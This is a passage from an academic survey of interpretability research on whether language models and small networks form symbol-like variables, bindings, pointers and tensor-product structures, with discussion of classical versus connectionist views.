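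Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. At the end of each assignment, they found 10 directions in the residual stream vector that carried the number and 26 that carried the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 per cent of the time. An experimenter can therefore change a variable's name or value without replacing the whole vector.

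*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,000 random programs, where all occurrences of a variable form a tight cluster regardless of the surrounding code. This is weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' result, because the study first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's name, so some clustering was to be expected. Wu and colleagues selected their directions in a similar way but then tested them by intervention.

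The network sometimes skips the chain. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has two or more steps, an early layer sends the number straight to the end of the program. The network learned this shortcut in the second phase of training and kept using it until training ended. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. On inputs where the network relies on the shortcut, it is only weakly equivalent to a chain-following program. In chains of four steps, the interventions could trace the value only as far as the second link. The network still answered almost all of these programs correctly, so part of its method remains unknown.

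Another difference is that a conventional program can follow a chain of any length by repeating one instruction, while this network uses later layers for later steps and has only twelve layers. Wu and colleagues tested no chains longer than four steps, so they did not establish where the mechanism stops working.

Transformers can also combine such circuits with arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained transformers to look up the values of variables and add them using modular arithmetic. The models mastered addition without variables before they had fully learned to handle assignments.

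### Variables for abstract patterns

Wu and colleagues' programs name their variables explicitly. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables that a model has to create itself. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made of randomly chosen words, such as "cat tree cat" and "lamp road lamp", and then an incomplete third, "fish coin". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "fish"; for ABB it would be "coin". The model was right 95 per cent of the time. Marcus and colleagues had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

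Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the other two. They record which position it matches, and so whether it is an A or a B, but not the word itself.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these records to predict that an A comes next.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills the A position in the incomplete example, which is "fish".

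The last stage corresponds to dereferencing in a conventional program, which means using a pointer to fetch the value it points to.

If the symbolic reading is right, the model should encode the same word differently when it plays a different role. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cat tree cat" and "tree cat cat", which both end in "cat" but follow different rules. When they copied the outputs of the relevant heads from one run into the other, the model shifted towards the answer given by the first run's rule. Removing the strongest heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least relevant heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were removed. The patching and removal tests each used only 20 prompts.

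Symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads, since a head's scores on the two measures had a correlation of only 0.13. They overlap much more (correlation 0.82) with the heads that produce function vectors, the patterns that make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite.

That overlap raises a doubt about how abstract the variables are. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that inserting a function vector can change a model's behaviour even though the vector differs between prompt formats. So an intervention that works in one format doesn't show that the model uses the same variable in another. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two types of head retained some information about the particular words. They conclude that the model implements only an approximate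 version of the three stages, and suggest this could explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

### When a network learns a variable

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. These networks stored the two words of the incomplete example in separate subspaces and rotated them according to the rule so that the right word reached the output. A network can therefore share the first stage with Llama3-70B but apply the rule differently.

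To test whether a network had a general code for the rule, Li and Webb averaged its internal states over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. They then added the difference between the two averages to the network's state for a new example. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network switched to the other rule's answer.

The flip rate depended heavily on the training data. It was 0 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5 per cent with 100 and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent. In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B during training. As the share of these tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero. But accuracy on similar problems stayed nearly perfect, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a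 network has learned a variable.

Li and Webb also tested networks on tokens in a role those tokens had never played in training, much like Marcus's test of the network that had never seen a 1 in the last position. When every training token appeared in only one role, networks failed with 100 tokens but succeeded with 10,000. Even a plain feedforward network without attention succeeded, with a flip rate of 100 per cent at 10,000 tokens, so operations over variables do not require attention. However, this network uses the same code for a token wherever it occurs, which Marcus's network did not.

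A high flip rate is still only modest evidence of symbol processing. It shows that one direction in the network's states distinguishes ABA from ABB whatever the tokens are. Like B1 and B2 in the same-different task, this distinction is a variable with two values and no constituents. Li and Webb do not know how the feedforward network applies the rule after identifying it.

### Who has what

A model that reads about several people also has to remember which facts belong to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model labels each pair by adding a vector to both of its members:

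name vector = f(name) + b(k) and country vector = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g encode the words, and b and c give the labels for pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same label as Bob.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the facts. To swap the countries' labels in LLaMA-30B, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the two labels, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. The model's accuracy on the original facts fell from 99 to 0 per cent for the first person and from 100 to 3 per cent for the second. Swapping the names' labels as well restored accuracy to 97 and 99 per cent, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. The labels also worked across tasks. For example, labels taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy on three-person versions of the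 capitals task, where guessing gives 33 per cent.

Adding vectors normally loses information about what goes with what, as with the codes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Adding them works here because each word keeps its own vector at its own position in the text. These labelled words therefore meet Lormand's requirement that the parts of a symbolic expression occupy different places.

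The labels themselves are less like computer addresses. Feng and Steinhardt found that intermediate values also work as labels, but that the model confuses labels that are too similar, whereas a conventional computer can tell address 1 from address 2 as easily as from address 1,000. The model also used a different method, without labels of this kind, for one question-answering task.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes retrieval in terms of pointers. The model makes two copies of a label, such as one for "first character". It stores one copy, the address, next to the information to be retrieved, and places the other, the pointer, at the later token where it will need that information. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the information to that token.

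### Three ways to find an answer

Most of this work used texts with only a few pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20, and found that models combine three methods of retrieval. Their test uses two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the vector at the last token of the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The result depends on what the vector contains:

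- The positional mechanism stores "second pair", so the answer becomes "jam".
- The lexical mechanism stores "Ann", so the answer becomes "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the word "pie", so the answer becomes "pie".

The reflexive mechanism takes an indirect route to answering questions such as "Who loves tea?" because information moves only forwards through a text. The vector for "Tim" therefore cannot contain the later word "tea", so the model can't find "Tim" by looking for "tea" in that vector. It first has to obtain a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to retrieve the name.

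A pointer should fail if there is nothing for it to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second text so that its answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the first. When they copied the vector from the second text into the first, the model did not answer "cod". When they copied it one layer later, after retrieval, it did. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer rather than the answer. Of the findings about binding, this one looks most like classical computation.

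The overall pattern looks less classical. In lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism was reliable near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it determined only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many other answers came from neighbouring pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combined result by giving each pair i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex [if i = l] + w_ref [if i = r]

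where p, l and r are the pairs that the three mechanisms select, and the w terms are their weights. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ is greatest for pairs in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support a single pair, while the positional one also gives some support to its neighbours.

The predictions of this formula had a similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to those of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. An exact positional pointer scored only 0.44, worse than the 0.5 for treating all pairs as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its proportions change with the text, since adding long stretches of filler between the pairs weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise.

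*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate subspaces for order and word identity in the queries and keys of attention heads, and intervened on each. The balance between using position and using content also depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, whereas models also trained on images learned to match the content of the question, even when the question was about text.

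That paper calls matching by content "symbolic", while Yang and colleagues use the same word for variables that leave content out. A conventional program can do both, since it can look up a record by name or by number, but neither method is enough to make a system classical.

### When the facts change

Programs also update their variables, normally after each instruction. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. They looked for a similarly updated record of the boxes in CodeLlama-13B by training simple classifiers to read it from the model's final state. The classifiers could tell with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether an object was in the box asked about, but they correctly located objects among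 all the boxes less than 30 per cent of the time. The model seems to gather the relevant information only when it reaches the question.

Adding an object uses a mechanism similar to the one for the original description. But to remove an object, the model attaches a "remove" tag to the object itself rather than to the object-box pair, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This did no harm in the original test, because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause mistakes in three new situations, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

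| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text says to remove a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and someone removes the one in box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the mistakes in the first two situations, which confirms that the tag caused many of them. A program that stored the contents of each box separately would not make these mistakes, but one that kept a single list of removed objects could. The errors therefore rule out the obvious symbolic algorithm, but not all symbolic algorithms. The larger model succeeded with the peach, so not all transformers have this fault.

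*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a circuit that produces the correct answer after two boxes swap their contents. The experiments used only objects with single-token names and tested only one swap at a time, so they do not show that models can carry out a long series of updates.

### Pointers with imprecise addresses

These experiments support the implementational view more strongly than the arithmetic circuits do. Through training alone, the networks developed labels that an experimenter can swap, pointers that fail when their target is missing, and memory entries whose name and value can change separately. A label is a good candidate for a symbol if swapping it makes the network attach a fact to Bob instead of Alice, and Stich expected that we would find no symbols in a network.

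A defender of the implementational view could treat the confusion in long lists as a limit of the machinery running the algorithm, as Fodor and Pylyshyn treated people's difficulty with deeply nested sentences. The positional mechanism accounts for the model's behaviour well with two or three pairs, and on this view longer lists only add noise to it. This explains why answers come from neighbouring pairs, but not why the lexical and reflexive mechanisms take over in the middle of the list, since a noisy program should still follow the same steps.

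The subsymbolic view explains the mixture more easily, because several graded influences add up to one answer and an exact rule appears only where one of them dominates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula also gives the conditions under which the rule fails, which Smolensky thought a subsymbolic account should provide. But the formula's terms refer to pairs, names and pointers, which fits what Pinker and Prince called revisionist connectionism. The revised symbolic theory would have pointers with imprecise addresses and several competing ways to look up the same fact.

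All the variables in these experiments hold simple values, such as a digit, a word or a country. Marcus argued for this kind of variable, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition requires more. In a classical system, a variable can also hold a complex expression, such as "the woman who lives in Bangkok", and other operations can respond to the parts of that expression.

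## Symbol structures recovered from activation vectors

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to hold a whole structure, such as a sentence, in one vector. In 1990 he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to learn linguistic representations, but that if networks ever did learn them, explaining how would probably require this kind of analysis. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, he and three colleagues apply the analysis to networks that have learned such representations.

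### Fitting a formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER, short for Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations. The experimenter first guesses which items and positions a network's vectors record. A computer then fits this formula to the vectors:

E ≈ W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here E is the network's vector, f_i is an item, r_i is its position, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to allow for differences that do not affect the structure, like the difference between a height in feet and the same height in metres. A computer chooses f_i, r_i, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. The experimenter then replaces the real vector with the formula's output and runs the rest of the network. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information the rest of the network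 needs.

The simplest test used a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network reads the letters one at a time and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half produces the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten trained copies reversed every new list correctly, so the vector must record which letters occurred and where. McCoy and colleagues compared five ways of assigning positions, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

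| Scheme | Position of M | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
| Both directions | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | same as every other letter | 1 |

With positions counted in both directions, the reversing half was correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly. The formula can fail because it is restrictive. If a vector records positions from the left, the vector for Q M Z, minus the one for Q S, plus the one for V S, must equal the one for V M Z. The two Qs cancel because both are first. If the vector records positions from the right, they do not cancel, because Q is third from the end in Q M Z and second from the end in Q S.

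The neighbour-based scheme, which resembles the coding of sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, fit worse than counting in both directions, although it has far more parameters. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain a good fit. But counting in both directions includes the count from each end, so it would also fit a network that used only the count from the right. The result shows that some code of this form works, but it doesn't show which positions the network distinguishes.

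The method gave similar results for other network designs. McCoy and colleagues trained four types of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists. Counting in both directions gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3 per cent in all twelve combinations of network and task. The scheme without order also worked fairly well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter.

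### Codes that store position as size

A formula of this kind covers many codes besides Smolensky's original one. An unusual example is the code mentioned earlier, in which a vector's size gives a symbol's position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found it in the smallest of their networks, which had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30.

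Suppose Q is (1, 0), M is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The code for Q M Q is then (1.01, 0.1). The first number is larger, so the first symbol is Q. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1). The second number is now larger, so the second symbol is M. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third symbol is Q. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

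The usual linear methods miss such a code because all positions share the same directions. The table shows how often interventions meant to change only part of the sequence had exactly the predicted effect. One linear method assumed that the network stores each symbol separately, and the other that it stores neighbouring pairs.

| Units in the network | Linear, single symbols | Linear, pairs | Onion |
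|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A network that gives every symbol its own direction in every position needs around 300 directions, which is a lot to fit into 64 units. An onion code needs only 30. The largest networks had room for separate directions and used them. The onion intervention also worked on these networks, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code.

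An onion code is still a sum of items bound to positions, and W can turn a tensor product into an onion code by selecting the products that scale the item correctly. DISCOVER could therefore fit an onion code, although a linear method could not read the positions from it. McCoy and colleagues accept that their method cannot tell such related codes apart. They claim more generally that a network binds items to positions by multiplication and adds the results.

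The difference between these codes still matters to the dispute about symbols because a tensor product with independent position vectors gives direct access to any position, like computer memory, while an onion code has to be read in order. Csordás and colleagues studied only small recurrent networks and did not look for onion codes in transformers.

### Sentences in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to the more recent Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so they had to choose one that might represent a whole sentence. They chose the one at the full stop because that is the earliest position from which a model can look back at every word.

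To check this choice, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. It made no mistakes on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". On lists of three to five nouns, it was typically right more than 85 per cent of the time. It typically reconstructed more than half of the complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", with one wrong word counting as a failure.

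With the formula's vectors, the same transformer reconstructed all the simple sentences, and it reconstructed lists about as well as before. For complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared word order, counted from both ends, with grammatical positions such as "subject of the main clause". Word order fitted much better. Training the transformer to output words in order could have caused this, so they trained new transformers to output the sentence's grammatical tree instead, but word order still fitted better.

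This structure is weaker than a linguist's tree, because a sequence of words in numbered places has constituents but does not group "the polite runner" into a phrase. Other tokens may hold more grammar than the full stop does. Marcolli (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, examined probes, which are tools that reconstruct grammatical trees from a model's vectors. Their accuracy differs between grammatical relations, and much of the difference depends on how far apart the related words usually are and how much that distance varies. Where the vectors do contain grammar, it seems to be mixed with word order.

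The full-stop experiments also leave open whether the language model uses the structure, since a different network did the reconstruction.

### Six tasks in one model

In the next experiment, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks that a short symbolic program could solve. The model had to produce the answers itself.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
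| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Apply a function that puts Q at the front of a list to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the tutor. | The detective recognizes the tutor. |
| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

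The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors at all 25 layers for everything in the prompt except the fixed instructions. The model then answered using the replacements. The best version of the formula assumed that each token's vector records that token and all earlier ones, with positions specific to the task. For instance, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would record "spy" as the subject noun relative to the verb.

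With this version, accuracy stayed close to the model's own on every task. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Assuming that each token's vector represents only that token gave worse results, so the vectors seem to combine several items. In the three grammar tasks, using simple word order worked almost as well as using grammatical positions.

The result depends on positions that McCoy and colleagues worked out in advance. In arithmetic, a digit's position included its place in the expression, whether it had a minus sign and which operators came before it. They supplied the positions because they wanted to study how a network encodes structure rather than which structure it encodes. An earlier version of the method identified positions automatically in small recurrent networks, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a large model on ordinary text.

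### Editing words and positions

An experimenter can edit a tensor product code by subtracting one item's contribution and adding another's, as in the earlier change from "QM" to "MM". McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's activation vectors this way, using contributions calculated from the formula.

They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits moved a word without changing it. In the present-tense task, changing only the position attached to "polite" could turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists. Moving an adjective like this worked 98 per cent of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8 per cent and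 moving a prepositional phrase 89.2 per cent.

Editing the vectors at a word was nearly enough to replace it. Moving a word also required editing the vectors of later words, so information about structure is spread more widely than information about the words themselves.

Since word order had fitted the grammar tasks so well, these edits might simply have moved words along a line. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

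- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" next to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If the edits affected only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence should work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases, like these, the matching edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time and the mismatched edit at most 7 per cent. The difference was less clear with relative clauses, where the mismatched edit worked 61 per cent of the time in one case. GPT-OSS therefore responds to grammatical position, though not always independently of word order.

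This is closer to the classical definition than the pointers and labels in the previous section, because the model responds to a part's position in a larger structure. But to move a relative clause, the experimenters had to edit every word in it, because the formula binds single words to positions. The tensor product method also allows an item to be a structure, such as a phrase, but McCoy and colleagues did not test that.

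### Combinations the formula has not seen

GPT-OSS might instead have an unrelated vector for every combination of word and position, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object", like the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. If so, the recovered structures would be much weaker evidence for symbolic processing.

To check whether DISCOVER could detect such a code, McCoy and colleagues built one. They gave every letter-position pair its own random vector and trained a network to read the sums of these vectors. The formula fitted this code well, so the accuracies reported above do not rule out such a code. But the formula failed completely on pairs that were absent from the data used to fit it.

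They therefore repeated the experiments with some pairs left out. The formula might see C in other places but never in third position, and would then have to construct the vector for a list with C third. This is possible only if the network represents C and third position in a consistent way. If it does not, the best strategy is to place the familiar letters and guess where the others go. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is

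1/n! = 1/(1 × 2 × … × n)

or a half for two pairs, a sixth for three and one in 24 for four.

The formula did much better than this for nearly all the letter networks, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. This is the strongest evidence that the networks use the same code for an item in different positions, contrary to what Stich expected. The combinations tested were new to the formula but not to the network, so the result does not show that a network can handle new combinations.

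In the trials used to tune the method, the formula was right 43 per cent of the time on arithmetic with two unfamiliar pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On the other tasks it was right at least 94 per cent of the time. The small loss of accuracy in arithmetic therefore does not show that GPT-OSS uses the same code for 7 in every position.

Success on unfamiliar pairs also depended on how the computer fitted the formula. A formula with enough dimensions can give each pair its own vector even if the network does not. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that favours fewer dimensions. With five unfamiliar pairs, the penalty raised accuracy on the full stops of three language models from 0 to between 86 and 90 per cent. The failure on the random code suggests that the penalty cannot create regularities in the network's vectors, but without it the formula may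 not capture the regularities that are there.

### When the idealised vectors work better

The small transformer reconstructed complex sentences more accurately from the formula's vectors than from the language models' own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 per cent of them from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. This is odd because the transformer was trained only on the models' own vectors.

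An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an ideal code uses +1 for "poet" and −1 for "spy", but the model's values scatter around these. A network trained on the scattered values will learn to treat positive numbers as "poet" and negative ones as "spy". It will mistake a "poet" with a value of −0.1 for a "spy", but never one with a value of exactly +1.

McCoy and colleagues regard this as the most direct evidence for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in a limit but realise them only approximately. They argue that the ideal structure must be present in some sense, or the transformer would not have learned to rely on it. But the actual vectors match it imperfectly. The edits to GPT-OSS also fit this view, since they usually worked but failed about a tenth of the time. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks approach the limit through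 more training, larger size, greater numerical precision or less noise.

Part of the gap arises because the formula starts from the sentence itself, so it can restore a word that has almost disappeared from the model's vector. The real vector also carries information for predicting what comes next, which may interfere with reconstruction. The comparison shows that the real vectors differ from the ideal ones, but not that they differ because they encode the symbols imprecisely.

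A defender of the implementational view can also argue that the voltages in a computer vary around their ideal values, but we don't conclude that the computer only approximates its program. Likewise, a failed edit may mean that the experimenters estimated a vector badly or chose the wrong positions, not that GPT-OSS has imprecise symbols. If the departures are only noise, they are part of the implementation, like the bounce in Touretzky's thermostat.

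The comparison with a computer is incomplete because a computer's circuits restore each voltage to a standard level before the error can grow. McCoy and colleagues did not study how GPT-OSS processes its vectors after forming them, so they cannot say whether it does anything similar. They suggest that the departures may help a network combine exact structure with the looser statistical patterns of language, but they did not test this.

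### Numbers that vary by degrees

Departures from a symbolic program are harder to dismiss as noise if they follow a pattern. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) reports such a pattern in networks that learn to count. The networks read between 1 and 20 tokens and then a signal, after which they had to produce the same number of tokens and stop. The training data contained no symbols for numbers.

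One program for this task keeps a single count that goes up during the first phase, goes down during the second, and stops at zero. To test whether recurrent networks used such a count, Grant and colleagues looked for a rotation that would let them copy it from one run into another. In one type of network, copying the count changed the output as predicted 95 per cent of the time. The figures were 48 and 42 per cent for a rival program, which keeps a separate count for each phase and compares the two.

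Copying was less reliable when the new count was high or far from the old one, whereas a conventional program can change a variable from 3 to 17 as easily as from 3 to 4. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count "symbol-like", and compare the pattern to people's performance on number tasks, which also varies with the size of the numbers and the distance between them. However, both the networks and the procedure that searched for the rotation had more examples of low counts to learn from, because low counts occur on the way to every high one, so part of the pattern may come from the search.

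Wider networks tended to match the single-count program better, which is expected if networks approach a symbolic program as they grow. Grant and colleagues suspect that extra units make it easier to keep the count separate from other information. Wider networks also used separate directions instead of onion codes.

Csordás and colleagues found linear methods too strict, but Grant and colleagues found that some can be too permissive. In a version of the task with the same token in both phases, a rotation transferred the single count only 37 per cent of the time. A more flexible linear mapping raised this to 99 per cent, but it also transferred the two separate counts 97 and 98 per cent of the time. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a mapping that can mix variables will recover either the single count or the separate ones.

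Small transformers recalculated the count at each step from the earlier tokens instead of storing a running count. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's state in the middle of the task with one from a different run, its behaviour did not change about 96 per cent of the time. Updating a stored count requires a new layer for every step, and these transformers had only two layers.

### What an eliminativist can still say

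Although Grant and colleagues include a founder of the eliminative approach, they do not reject symbolic descriptions. They write that networks can match a symbolic algorithm more and more closely under ideal conditions. But they add that this tends to happen in narrow tasks, and they repeat McClelland's caution about symbolic accounts of language.

An eliminativist can apply the same argument to McCoy and colleagues' results. A short program could solve each of their six tasks perfectly, and the sentences came from fixed grammars, so the tasks strongly favour keeping track of words and positions. McCoy and colleagues agree that their experiments do not cover the many patterns in ordinary language that hold only partly. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay from the same tradition, argues that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, and that both people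 and networks can internalise approximations of the symbol systems they use. On that account, GPT-OSS learned its tensor products from text and code, and their presence is not evidence that intelligence needs symbols as its basic operations. McCoy and colleagues allow, citing Griffiths and colleagues, that the structure may emerge only in networks trained on the products of symbolic systems.

This argument limits how far the results extend, but it does not account for them. The edits changed GPT-OSS's answers, and the formula predicted vectors for combinations that were not used to fit it. A description that makes both possible is more than a convenient summary, at least for these tasks. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares the symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture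 only from a distance. The eliminativist has to explain why changing one element of that structure, such as the position of "polite", changes what the model does next.

The eliminativist's better reply is that DISCOVER describes the vectors a network produces but not the steps between them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a feather without explaining how feathers grow. Most networks have no component that calculates a tensor product, so GPT-OSS must build these vectors in some other way, which need not be symbolic.

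## Replacing a network with a program

McCoy and colleagues replaced a language model's vectors with a formula, but the network still performed the steps between them. A stricter test of the implementational view would replace those steps too. If a network only implements a program, running the program in its place should give the same outputs, including the same mistakes.

### From programs to networks

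Turning a program into a network is easier than the reverse. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions each position reads from, as attention does, and "aggregate" averages the values there. Other operations compute a new value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. For example, a program can find the share of a's in "abaa" by marking each "a" with 1 and each "b" with 0, selecting every position and averaging, which gives 0.75.

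Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting network implements its program by construction, so transformers can implement symbolic programs, but this does not show whether training produces such networks. Compiled networks are also unusual. Their attention is all-or-nothing, and they often have more layers than they need, as Sun and Toneva note.

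In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) hand-built a 280-parameter transformer that provably evaluates any fully bracketed Boolean expression. Each pass evaluates the innermost brackets, so "((1 or 0) and (not 0))" becomes "(1 and 1)" and then "1". This is a classical symbol system, because its operations depend on how the parts of an expression are arranged. When the researchers trained the same design from random starting values on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, it reached an exact solution. However, they had designed it to track bracket depth and repeat a single step, so training had to supply only the rest of the algorithm.

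### A three-step algorithm and the parts it omits

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described the procedure in three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence.
2. Discard the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Different groups of heads carry out different parts of this algorithm. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

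The circuit also contains heads that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Backup name movers normally contribute little, but they start copying the correct name if researchers remove the main name movers. The three steps explain why the model answers "Mary", but they do not predict how confident it will be or how it will respond when heads are removed. A defender of the implementational view can regard the backup heads as spare parts. The negative heads are harder to dismiss, since they affect the output even when the network is intact.

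Such opposition is common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of individual components to the predicted token's score in 18 models. The contributions against that token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, eight components were enough to produce the same token after Oskin set all the others at that position to zero, while eight randomly chosen components never produced it in any of 115 predictions. Oskin thinks the other components mostly maintain the running vector, since about three quarters of what a layer adds to it is a fixed linear function of what the layer received. But this analysis finds a separate set of components for each prediction, so it does not yet provide one program that covers them all.

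*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measures how much of a 410-million-parameter model's performance on sentences with repeated names a few attention heads can explain. The model's performance fell below chance at one stage of training. Transplanting one head that suppresses the repeated name from the fully trained model into the model at that stage closed 67.9 per cent of the performance gap between the two. Adding eight heads that write the correct name raised this to 88.1 per cent.

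### Testing a hypothesis by substitution

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a general test called causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which differences between inputs matter to each part of a network. The test then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from random inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that one head records only that the second name is the repeated one. The head's output for the sentence about Mary and John should then be interchangeable with its output for "When Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to". If the head also carries the name "John", the swap will make the model's predictions worse.

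Researchers usually report the result as the percentage of performance recovered, much as they measure the effect of a patch. A score of 100 per cent is the intact network's performance, and 0 per cent is its performance when the substitutions destroy all the relevant information.

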